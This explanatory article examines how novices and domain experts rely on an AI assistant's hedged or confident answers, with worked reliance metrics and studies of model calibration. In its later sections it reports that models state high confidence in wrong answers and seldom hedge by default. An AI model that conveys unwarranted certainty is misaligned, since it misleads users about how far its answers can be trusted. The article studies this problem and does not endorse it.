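# How Novices and Experts Read an AI Assistant's Confident or Hedged Wording

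## Hedges, expertise and the measurement of reliance

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on a vast body of text to produce more of it. An assistant may state its answer flatly or add a hedge, which is wording that weakens a claim or marks doubt about it. Researchers in human-computer interaction study whether readers accept the answer, reject it or check it, and whether knowing the subject changes how they respond.

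Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a person on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen for a headache. The assistant could answer flatly, "No, ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding," or hedge, "I'm not sure, but it seems the answer is no, because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding." Both answers give the same correct advice. A patient has little besides the wording to go on, so after the hedged answer he might call a pharmacist, or he might decide that nobody really knows and take the tablet. A haematologist already knows about the interaction, so she learns nothing about ibuprofen from the hedge, though she may learn something about the assistant. If the assistant wrongly answered "Yes, that is safe," the haematologist would catch the error, but the patient probably wouldn't.

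Stories like this make three claims sound obvious: domain experts make good use of well-calibrated hedges, novices trust fluent confidence too much, and novices reject correct answers because the assistant hedged them. Hedges are well calibrated when the confidence they express matches how often the answers are right. Testing these claims properly requires an experiment that both varies the wording and compares people who know the field with people who don't. Most experiments do only one of these, so what their results show about the claims depends heavily on what each experimenter counted as a hedge, an expert and reliance.

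### Kinds of hedge

A word list is the crudest way to find hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps", "seems" and "unclear" as hedges, and "clearly", "obviously" and "definitely" as their opposite. It ignores a match that closely follows "not", so "not clearly" isn't counted as certainty. This works for counting, but the list has no entry for "I'm not sure", and it misses a bare "No", which contains no certainty word. Confident wording, as readers meet it, covers any phrasing that states an answer flatly or strengthens it, including a bare "No".

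Hedges differ in whose doubt they express. "I'm not sure, but" attributes the doubt to the assistant. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), using categories from linguistics, groups "I think" and "I believe" with it as phrases that lower the speaker's commitment. An impersonal hedge such as "it is unclear" doesn't specify whose doubt it is, and a reader could take it to mean that medicine has no settled answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds directly in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They took a search assistant's replies to yes-or-no medical questions, replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with either "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" or "It's unclear, but it seems like" (or close variants), and left the rest unchanged.

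Attributed hedges, such as "the study suggests", are harder to interpret because the verb weakens the claim while the mention of a study may strengthen it. *Navigating the Grey Area* accordingly treats phrases that refer to a source as either weakening a claim, as in "I heard", or strengthening it, as in "according to research in the latest issue of Nature". How much weight an attribution deserves depends on the source, which a novice is badly placed to judge.

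A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, please consult a doctor," cannot help readers pick out wrong answers if it appears under every answer. Readers may suspect that an answer-specific hedge is just another disclaimer, and a few of the participants Kim and colleagues questioned thought the hedges were there to protect against liability. Readers have some reason to be suspicious because, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, people in conversation hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, especially with someone of higher status.

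*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates verbal expressions of uncertainty from numerical ones, such as a probability, and from graphical ones. If an assistant attaches "70%" to a batch of answers, anyone can check whether about seven in ten were right. Checking "I'm not sure" in the same way requires first deciding what percentage it stands for. Whether assistants' hedges track their errors at all is a further question.

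### What counts as expertise

Here, a domain expert is a reader trained and practised in the subject of the question, and a novice is one who knows little about it, however much they use AI. Researchers also measure several other things as expertise, and results for one don't transfer to another.

Experience with AI is the kind of expertise most easily confused with knowledge of the subject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants reported how often they used chatbots and answered questions on AI literacy. Someone who scores well on both may know that fluent answers are sometimes false, but that won't help them spot a false answer about warfarin. Mei and colleagues interviewed twelve people who used language models every day. The researchers gave them long AI-written texts on topics chosen to be familiar by name but not in detail, and asked them to highlight anything doubtful.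 Participants often felt a general unease about the text but questioned no particular claim when they lacked background knowledge, whereas partial knowledge let them find specific conflicts with what they knew. The study was small and did not compare participants with specialists, but it suggests that field knowledge helps people identify which claims to doubt.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology and recorded their years since residency, the period of specialist training. Three were still residents, and twenty had finished at least ten years earlier. Splitting this group by seniority compares experts with other experts, so even if the results did not vary with seniority, they would not show how laypeople would have behaved.

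General education is an even weaker guide to expertise. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, and reported how many had finished high school, a bachelor's degree or a master's. It's hard to see why a master's degree in just any subject would help someone spot a fake review.

Many researchers measure knowledge of the field itself by asking participants how much they know. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and noted that researchers mostly capture expertise through fixed self-reports. But a high self-rating can come from knowing a lot or from not noticing how little one knows. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes the second case in its subtitle as an illusion of competence that can hinder appropriate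 reliance, and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that people who overestimated their own performance made too little use of an accurate AI. Both kinds of self-described expert would override the assistant, but only those who know the field well would be right to. If a researcher sorts readers by self-rating, both kinds end up in the same group, and their opposite results can cancel out. A short test on the subject avoids this.

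In any case, true experts are rare in this literature. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay users or crowd workers.

### Two experimental designs

Reliance means letting the assistant's answer determine one's own. It is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

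In the simpler of the two main designs, readers see the question and the assistant's answer together, then give their own answer, and the researcher counts how often the two answers agree. Kim and colleagues used this design with crowd workers. Agreement alone overstates reliance because people sometimes reach the same answer without help. One group in the study never saw the assistant, which gave a measure of this overlap. That group's answers matched the assistant's 58.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the group that read unhedged answers, so only the difference of about 22 points can be attributed to the assistant.

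If the researcher also knows which of the assistant's answers were right, they can split agreement into more useful quantities. Overreliance is accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines both terms this way. The three claims about hedges concern discrimination, which is how far a reader's acceptance (or rating) differs between right and wrong answers.

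In the other design the reader answers first, then sees the assistant's answer, and may revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some form of it, and four used the show-at-once design, so a few used both. Having the reader answer first lets the researcher see when a reader changes their mind. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adds the argument that people who get the answer along with the question have less reason to engage with it, which can make overreliance look artificially high.

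Many people consult an assistant because they have no answer of their own, as the patient with the headache did. *Does More Advice Help?* defends showing the recommendation upfront because people often meet AI advice this way. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for a first answer because they deliberately chose questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. If novices have to answer before seeing the advice, their "initial judgement" may be a guess. The answer-first design is better at isolating the assistant's influence, but the show-at-once design is closer to how novices use assistants, so results from the two shouldn't be averaged together.

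### RAIR and RSR in 100 decisions

The answer-first design allows two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the reader switched to the AI's answer, calculated only from cases where the reader was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the reader kept their own answer, calculated only from cases where the reader was right at first and the AI was wrong. Higher values are better for both measures.

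Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions.

| Reader's first answer | Assistant's answer | Decisions | Reader ends with the assistant's answer | Reader ends with the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 21 of 30, or 70%, from the third row. RSR is 12 of 20, or 60%, from the second. Both measures exclude the other 50 decisions because the reader and assistant agreed from the start, so no one can tell whether the reader relied on the assistant.

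Overreliance, as defined above, includes cases in which the reader's first answer matched the assistant's. The assistant was wrong 30 times and the reader ended with its answer in 18 of those cases, so overreliance is 60%. Schemmer and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases in which the reader gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one. This happened in 8 of the 20 cases in which the reader was right at first and the assistant was wrong, or 40%. Two papers can therefore report very different overreliance from the same behaviour. Underreliance is 9 of 70 (13%) on the broad definition and 9 of 30 (30%) on the narrow one.

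In disagreements, this reader switched to the assistant's answer 70% of the time when it was right (RAIR) and 40% of the time when it was wrong (100% minus RSR). The 30-point gap shows that something helped the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If RAIR and RSR add up to 100%, the gap is zero, and the reader might as well have switched at random.

This makes it risky to read either ratio alone. In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, crowd workers who saw advice without an explanation had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. They switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, which the respectable-looking RSR would not show by itself.

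### Why averages mislead

Suppose the 100 questions, first answers and assistant are the same, but the reader can't tell good advice from bad and switches in a fixed share of disagreements, and that confident wording raises this share from 20% to 80%.

| | Switches in 20% of disagreements | Switches in 80% of disagreements | Reader in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant | 60% | 90% | 79% |
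| Final accuracy | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| RAIR | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| RSR | 80% | 20% | 60% |

Accuracy rises by six points and agreement by thirty, although the random switcher has learned nothing about which answers to believe. Accuracy rises only because the assistant is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements. If it were right in only 20, the same confident wording would lower accuracy, and hedging every answer would raise it. The experimenter can therefore partly choose whether hedging looks helpful by choosing how often the assistant errs. In their experiment, Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, and the assistant was right on four of the eight questions.

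*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this distinction into its method by separately measuring what people lose by relying too much or too little overall and what they lose by failing to tell the cases apart. In the data from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that people could tell the two apart.

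An improvement in average accuracy can also hide harm. The dermatologists Chanda and colleagues tested were more accurate overall with the assistant's help, correcting 110 wrong first answers but abandoning 23 right ones.

Trust ratings measure reliance even less directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Experts' ratings can also differ from their behavior. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, though the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A hedge may therefore lower a reader's trust without changing what the reader does.

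Experts can show more discrimination than novices even when they don't use the assistant. A specialist who ignores it and gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, with errors unrelated to the assistant's, will agree with 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, a gap of 80 points. A novice guessing at random would show no gap. To find out whether the specialist makes better use of a hedge than the novice, a researcher has to measure how much each person's discrimination changes when the hedge is added, and compare the two changes.

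## What a hedge is worth to readers who know more or less

When a reader and an assistant disagree on a yes-or-no question, the reader should side with whichever is more often right on questions of that kind. Nitzan and Paroush proved a general version of this rule in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich state it as a weighted vote in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). A voter who is right with probability p has weight log(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the larger total weight wins. The proof assumes that the voters err independently and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand.

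With only two votes, the heavier one always wins. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) works through the case of two advisers who are right with probabilities p₁ > p₂ > 0.5. The best rule for combining their answers is right with probability p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂), which equals p₁. So a reader who knows only how accurate she and the assistant are overall can't beat the better of the two by combining their answers. To do that, she has to know on which questions the assistant is the weaker source, and she may be able to tell from its hedges.

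For two sources, the rule holds even if their errors overlap. Questions that both get right add equally to both scores, so any difference in accuracy must come from questions on which they disagree. But both accuracies must be measured on the same questions, so an expert's overall score is the wrong one to use if the assistant hedges mostly on questions that she also finds hard.

### The same hedge for a novice and an expert

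Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is confident on 60 and gets 54 of them right (90%). It hedges on the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). Anyone who accepts every answer gets 80 right.

A novice who is right 55% of the time without help overrides every hedged answer with his own. He gets 22 of the 40 hedged questions right, instead of the 26 he would have got by accepting the assistant's answers, and his total falls from 80 to 76. An expert who is right 75% of the time without help does the same and gets 30 of the 40 right, so her total rises from 80 to 84.

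If the novice's and the expert's errors are independent of the assistant's, the novice corrects about 8 of its mistakes and rejects about 12 of its right answers. The expert corrects 10 or 11 and rejects 6 or 7. She also rejects right answers because the assistant hedged them, but she would get fewer answers right if she stopped rejecting hedged answers. An experimenter therefore can't establish that novices misuse hedges just by counting the right answers they reject. The experimenter also needs to know how well the same people do on the hedged questions by themselves.

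Better calibration wouldn't be enough to protect the novice. If the assistant had written "I'm about 65% sure," he would still lose four points by overriding it, even though the figure would be exactly right. He has to compare the 65% with his own 55%, which he may well overestimate.

The weights, calculated with natural logarithms, are 0.20 for the novice's vote, 0.62 for a hedged answer, 1.10 for the expert's vote and 2.20 for a confident answer. It would take four such novices, judging independently and all agreeing, to outweigh one hedged answer. Two experts who agreed would exactly balance a confident one.

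The next table gives the best score out of 100 that readers of different ability could reach with and without the hedges.

| Reader's accuracy alone | Best score without hedges | Best score with hedges | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 65% | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 75% | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| 80% | 80 | 86 | 6 |
| 85% | 85 | 88 | 3 |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 0 |

A hedge helps most when the reader is right exactly as often as the assistant. The gain disappears again for a specialist who is right 95% of the time, because she should ignore the assistant whether it hedges or not. So even in theory, hedges don't become steadily more useful as expertise grows.

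*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the same comparison to score real experiments. Its baseline is the performance of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. Its benchmark is the performance of a rational reader who picks the better source case by case, and the difference between the two is the most that collaboration could add. The framework also weights mistakes by how much they lower performance. A reader who is right 64% of the time and overrides an answer with a 65% chance of being right has broken the rule, but loses less than half a question in 100.

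### Changing the assumptions

Now suppose the hedges are uninformative, so the assistant is right 80% of the time with or without them. If readers override the hedged answers, the expert's accuracy falls to 78% and the novice's to 70%. Both should follow the assistant on every answer, hedged or not. The same is true in an experiment that assigns hedges at random, if the assistant is more accurate than its readers.

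Or suppose the hedges are informative but the expert struggles with the same questions as the assistant. She is still right 75% of the time overall, but that falls to 60% where the assistant hedges and rises to 85% where it doesn't. Overriding the assistant where it hedges now makes her right 78% of the time, so she too should follow its answers even then. Whether specialists and language models find the same questions hard probably varies by field, and an expert can't tell from a hedge whether she would find the question hard too.

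She may, however, know which questions she finds hard. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on half of the hedged questions and 55% on the other half, while the assistant is right 65% of the time on both. If she overrides the assistant only on the first half, she gets 32 of the 40 right and 86 in total, two more than if she overrides every hedged answer.

Real readers don't know these percentages and must estimate them from experience. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for all the values they might take. An expert can check the assistant's answers as she reads them and learn how often it is right when it hedges, but a novice usually needs someone else to check them.

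### Checking at a cost

A reader can often look the answer up. If checking always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile when its burden, as a fraction of the harm done by a wrong answer, is lower than the chance that the reader's best unchecked answer is wrong. For the novice, that chance is 10% after a confident answer and 35% after a hedged one. If the burden of checking is a fifth of the harm done by an error, he should accept the confident answers and check the hedged ones.

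Without hedges, each answer would have a 20% chance of being wrong, and he would do no better by checking. Either way, his 100 questions would leave him with the equivalent of 20 errors. With hedges, he gets 6 errors from the confident answers and checks the other 40, which is as bad for him as 8 more errors, for a total of 14. The hedges were worthless when his only alternative was his own guess, but now they save him the equivalent of 6 errors.

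The expert has a second clue, which is whether she agrees with the assistant. The table shows how likely each reader's best answer is to be wrong if they don't check it, assuming independent errors.

| Situation | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, reader agrees | 8% | 4% |
| Confident answer, reader disagrees | 12% | 25% |
| Hedged answer, reader agrees | 31% | 15% |
| Hedged answer, reader disagrees | 40% | 38% |

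When the burden of checking is set at 20%, the novice should check whenever the assistant hedges, and the expert should check whenever she disagrees with the assistant, whether or not it hedges. The pattern changes at other levels, but novices who treat hedges as a reason to check can get more use from them than experts do.

Even a hedged answer isn't worth checking if checking takes too much effort. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a trivia game in which players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for choosing to look it up. Under that scoring, a player should rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, including one that is right 65% of the time.

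### How models hedged in the 2024 studies

All of this depends on how well assistants' hedges track their errors, and early results were poor. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families 284 four-option exam questions, using 49 prompts. The models seldom indicated how certain their answers were unless prompted to, and even then most expressed certainty more often than they hedged. Answers worded as certain were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers were right 32% of the time.

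By the rule above, a reader who could only guess, and be right 25% of the time, should have accepted even the hedged answers. A reader who would get 40% right alone should have rejected the hedged answers, and one who would get 60% right should have ignored the models entirely. The study traced the models' tendency to avoid hedging largely to training on human feedback, because the people who rated answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

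Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how certain a model's wording sounds with its internal confidence, which they estimated by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the first. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models they tested expressed no uncertainty. When told to hedge if uncertain, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.70 for how well their wording matched their confidence, on a scale where a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. A model can be internally confident and wrong, though. If it gives the same wrong answer 20 times, its unhedged wording would count as faithful but mislead the reader.

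### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Since then, some models have become much better at hedging when asked, but their default wording still gives little warning that an answer may be wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on human ratings to score how confident an answer's wording sounds. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions.

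| Model | Default wording | Told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The hedges in the worked example have an AUROC of 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher when told to hedge, and GPT-5 stayed close to chance whether or not it was told to. Refusals counted as zero confidence, so the scores also reward a model for saying "I don't know."

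The same instruction cut the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4's expressed confidence and its accuracy from 54 percentage points to 20, but left GPT-5's at 47. Most people don't add such an instruction to their questions, so Tao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to hedge by default. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied only hedges that models produce unprompted. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question was about. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, a gap of 24 points, about the same as in the worked example. But the AUROC was only 0.56, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge,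 compared with 30% in the worked example.

About one answer in six was hedged, based on the paper's percentages. A reader who could answer half of the questions alone would score about 56% by following the models throughout and 58% by replacing the hedged answers with her own. Readers who knew fewer than 36% of the answers would have scored best by always following the models, and those who knew more than 60% by ignoring them. These figures are rough because the raters counted "likely" as unhedged and half of the prompts were deliberately incomplete.

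An unhedged answer also differs from one that an assistant marks as certain. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) breaks down the accuracy of "as far as I know" claims by wording for two systems, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model.

| Wording | Qwen system | Llama system |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| No marker of confidence | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
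| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |

The order is right in both systems. But the Qwen system used no marker in 67% of its answers, and a reader who read those as confident would overestimate their accuracy by about 21 points.

Assistants may do better at flagging a faulty question. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude mentioned the problem in 69.7% of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions, GPT in 60.4% and Phi, a smaller model, in 42.2%. The models Sadi and colleagues tested did much worse on questions with a missing subject. They asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases, but when they did answer, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or noted what was missing.

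A hedge might also add little to what readers can already tell from the question and the rest of the answer. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict when a language model's answer is wrong, partly by recognising questions that are hard for that model. Removing every hedge word from the answers changed the program's AUROC by only 0.0015. Human readers aren't trained on thousands of marked answers, so they may still need the hedge.

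### Whether a hedge means the same thing twice

An expert who has learned how much confidence an assistant's "probably" signals on one subject may misread it on another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They averaged a model's internal confidence when it used a given phrase, then used that average to predict its confidence when it used the phrase elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on similar questions and 26 points on a different task.

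The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across tasks, but largely because "no hedge" counted as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader is probably safer relying on whether there is a hedge at all than on the difference between "perhaps" and "possibly". The study measured the models' internal confidence, so it does not show how well the phrases track accuracy.

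Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's hedges became more informative when it had more room to reason. But *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examined the long working that reasoning models write out before they answer, and found that reasoning training alone didn't bring the wording of this working closer to the models' internal confidence. Prompts like those *MetaFaith* (2025) had tried on ordinary models mostly failed to help. One small DeepSeek model's working was about equally decisive on legal questions, where the model was right 76% of the time, and on a very hard expert-level exam, where it was right 6% of the time.

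Reasoning that contains no hedges may be a better sign that an answer is right. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), answers that followed such reasoning were right 96.1% of the time. They made up a quarter of all answers, but the share ranged from 0.9% for Gemini to 53.3% for Claude. Readers who see only the final answer also can't use this sign.

Part of the difficulty is choosing the words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated risk predictions and asked them to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty (0.57 under a different scoring method). All nine models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the exact figures didn't improve their choices. A model could therefore describe a risk well but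 convey poorly how far to trust the estimate.

### Overconfidence in newer models

Some of the newest models have been tested on the confidence they state as a number, which may not match their wording. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Of the 167 wrong answers with a rating, 72% were rated 80 or higher and 9% were rated below 50. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers at 90 or above. Those ratings averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right.

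When readers are choosing whether to follow or override an answer, that overconfidence hurts experts more than novices. A novice who is right 55% of the time should follow an answer that is right 83% of the time, even if he believes it is right 98.5% of the time. A specialist who is right 90% of the time should override the same answer, but would follow it if he believed the 98.5% figure. The overconfidence harms the novice when he decides whether to check the answer. If an error is ten times as bad as the effort of checking, he should check when the chance of error is 17%, but he wouldn't if he believed it was 1.5%.

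## How laypeople and specialists understand the words

A hedge helps readers only if they notice it and interpret it as some degree of doubt. Someone who accepts a hedged answer may have missed the word "probably" or taken it to mean "almost certainly". These two mistakes look the same in an experiment that records only what people decide, and specialist knowledge could affect either one.

### Noticing a hedge

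In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to read 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a feverish child. An AI tool wrote the chatbot's replies, eight in a confident tone and seven in a tentative one. The researchers judged the advice accurate in ten replies and inaccurate in five, but no clinician checked their judgements. Participants rated how far they agreed that the chatbot sounded confident on a seven-point scale. The figures below are averages of the published ratings, grouped by tone and accuracy.

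| | Confident tone | Tentative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.39 (5 replies) | 5.33 (5 replies) |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.01 (3 replies) | 4.10 (2 replies) |

Accuracy had a large effect on the scores, while tone had almost none. Every accurate reply scored well above 4, the neutral midpoint. A confident but inaccurate reply, which said that heartburn is "never dangerous" but ended with a disclaimer, scored 4.00. A tentative, inaccurate reply that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" scored 4.27.

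Some participants may have taken "sounds confident" to mean "sounds right". Their ratings varied more for each of the five inaccurate replies than for any of the accurate ones, which is consistent with this. If they did, knowing the subject could change how confident an answer seems, since an expert would recognise more of the wrong answers as wrong.

The study can't establish that people overlook hedges. Denecke and Gabarron did not check whether participants noticed the tentative tone, so the hedges may have been too slight. According to one of the two language models that summarised participants' comments, some wrote that words like "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence. The other model's summary did not mention this, and nobody compared either summary with human coding. The replies differed in content as well as tone, and the researchers did not vary the order or test every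 combination of tone, accuracy and disclaimer.

The same problems affect the study's data on behavior, which cover only what participants said they would do. Participants were more willing to follow the two inaccurate replies in a tentative tone (3.73 on average) than the three inaccurate replies in a confident tone (2.62), but the advice itself could explain the difference. Replies with a disclaimer did not consistently make more people want a second opinion.

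Participants also rated their health literacy by reporting how confident they were in understanding health information. Each step up the five-point scale was associated with 0.11 points less trust in the chatbot's advice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.226). Inaccurate advice, by comparison, lowered trust by two points. But 109 of the 115 participants placed themselves in the top three literacy categories, and the survey did not ask about education or profession. The analysis also tested only whether literacy was related to overall trust, so it could have missed knowledgeable readers who trusted accurate replies more and inaccurate ones less than others did.

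People do seem to notice more conspicuous hedges. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. Some participants saw the AI's original message. Others saw a version that also described the chosen piece and, where the AI had picked the wrong one, expressed uncertainty. Participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements with the original message and 36% with the description and hedge.

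Some of that drop may come from the added description, because participants could see the target pattern and might have realised that the piece didn't belong. Still, an expression of doubt added to a message is probably easier to notice than a "probably" inside an ordinary sentence. The puzzle requires no specialist knowledge, so it can't show whether experts notice hedges more often than novices do.

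### How scientists and laypeople rated the same claims

There is better evidence on whether specialists interpret hedged wording differently, but it comes from research on science communication. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examines generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Generics are a common kind of confident wording, since they state a finding without qualification.

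The researchers took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles, nine in psychology and nine in biomedicine, and wrote a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version of each. Every participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form, and different participants saw the same conclusion in different forms. Participants rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 for generalizability (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), for credibility, and for impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

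The study's 192 laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, and its 240 experts had a graduate or professional one. This definition of a layperson is loose, because 48 of the 192 named psychology or biomedicine as their field. The gap between specialists and people who know nothing about the subject is probably wider than the one in this study.

Across all participants and 100 sets of answers from two chatbots, a hedge lowered ratings of generalizability by 0.30 points, credibility by 0.14 and impact by 0.07. The table compares each group of experts with the laypeople. The last two columns show the difference between experts and laypeople in how much their ratings changed when a hedge replaced the generic. A negative figure means the experts' ratings dropped more. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

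| Group | Generalizability of generics | Credibility of generics | Extra effect of hedge on generalizability | Extra effect of hedge on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32* | −0.22* | −0.17* | +0.08 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48* | −0.24* | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Other scientists (20) | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Other experts (19) | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

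Psychologists and biomedical researchers judged flat statements to be less widely applicable and less credible than laypeople did. Experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople, and Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of the field matters more than postgraduate training. The result for the 19 other experts, who included humanities scholars, supports this. But there were only 20 other scientists, so their true generalizability rating could plausibly be anywhere from half a point below laypeople's to slightly above it, and the psychologists' rating differed from laypeople's by an amount within that range.

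The effect of hedges is less clear. When a claim was hedged, psychologists lowered their generalizability ratings by 0.17 points more than laypeople did, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that wording would sway scientists less. The extra drop for biomedical researchers was 0.11 points and not significant. The two figures are too close to be evidence that psychologists and biomedical researchers read hedges differently. On credibility, no group's response to hedging differed reliably from laypeople's.

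Even the psychologists' result could be due to chance. It was the only one of twelve comparisons (four groups of experts on three ratings) to reach significance, and if the tests were independent, at least one would do so by chance nearly half the time. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that their statistical model made it unnecessary.

The past tense separated the groups more clearly, though it isn't a hedge. When "reduce" became "reduced", psychologists lowered their generalizability ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 more. Relative to generics, both groups of specialists also gave past-tense claims more credibility than laypeople did. Specialists may read the past tense as a report of what happened in one study, while laypeople in this experiment still took it to apply broadly.

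Peters and colleagues considered two explanations for how experts read generics. Scientists might share an understanding that every finding has limits, and so treat a generic as already hedged. They would then rate the generic and hedged versions more alike than laypeople do. Or scientists might be more alert to overstatement, and mark a claim down when it goes further than the evidence. They would then rate the two versions further apart than laypeople do. The results were closer to this second pattern.

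A simpler possibility is that the experts doubted some of the findings. The researchers reply that such doubts would have lowered the ratings for every form of wording, not just generics. But knowing about a finding could also make its wording matter more. A psychologist who knows that an effect has appeared only among students can accept "people were less likely to cooperate" but reject "people are less likely to cooperate". The study didn't measure how familiar participants were with each finding, so it can't separate skill with wording from knowledge of the facts. Generalizability ratings may also reflect how broad a sentence sounds rather than how widely the reader believes the finding holds.

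The results also depend on the type of hedge. In each survey, four of the six hedged claims began with "the study suggests that" and two used "might". When asked how they would report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who chose a wording picked "this study suggests", and 6% picked the generic wording. "The study suggests" was the most popular choice among both laypeople and experts. Several respondents complained that "might" was too vague to be informative, and one wrote that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

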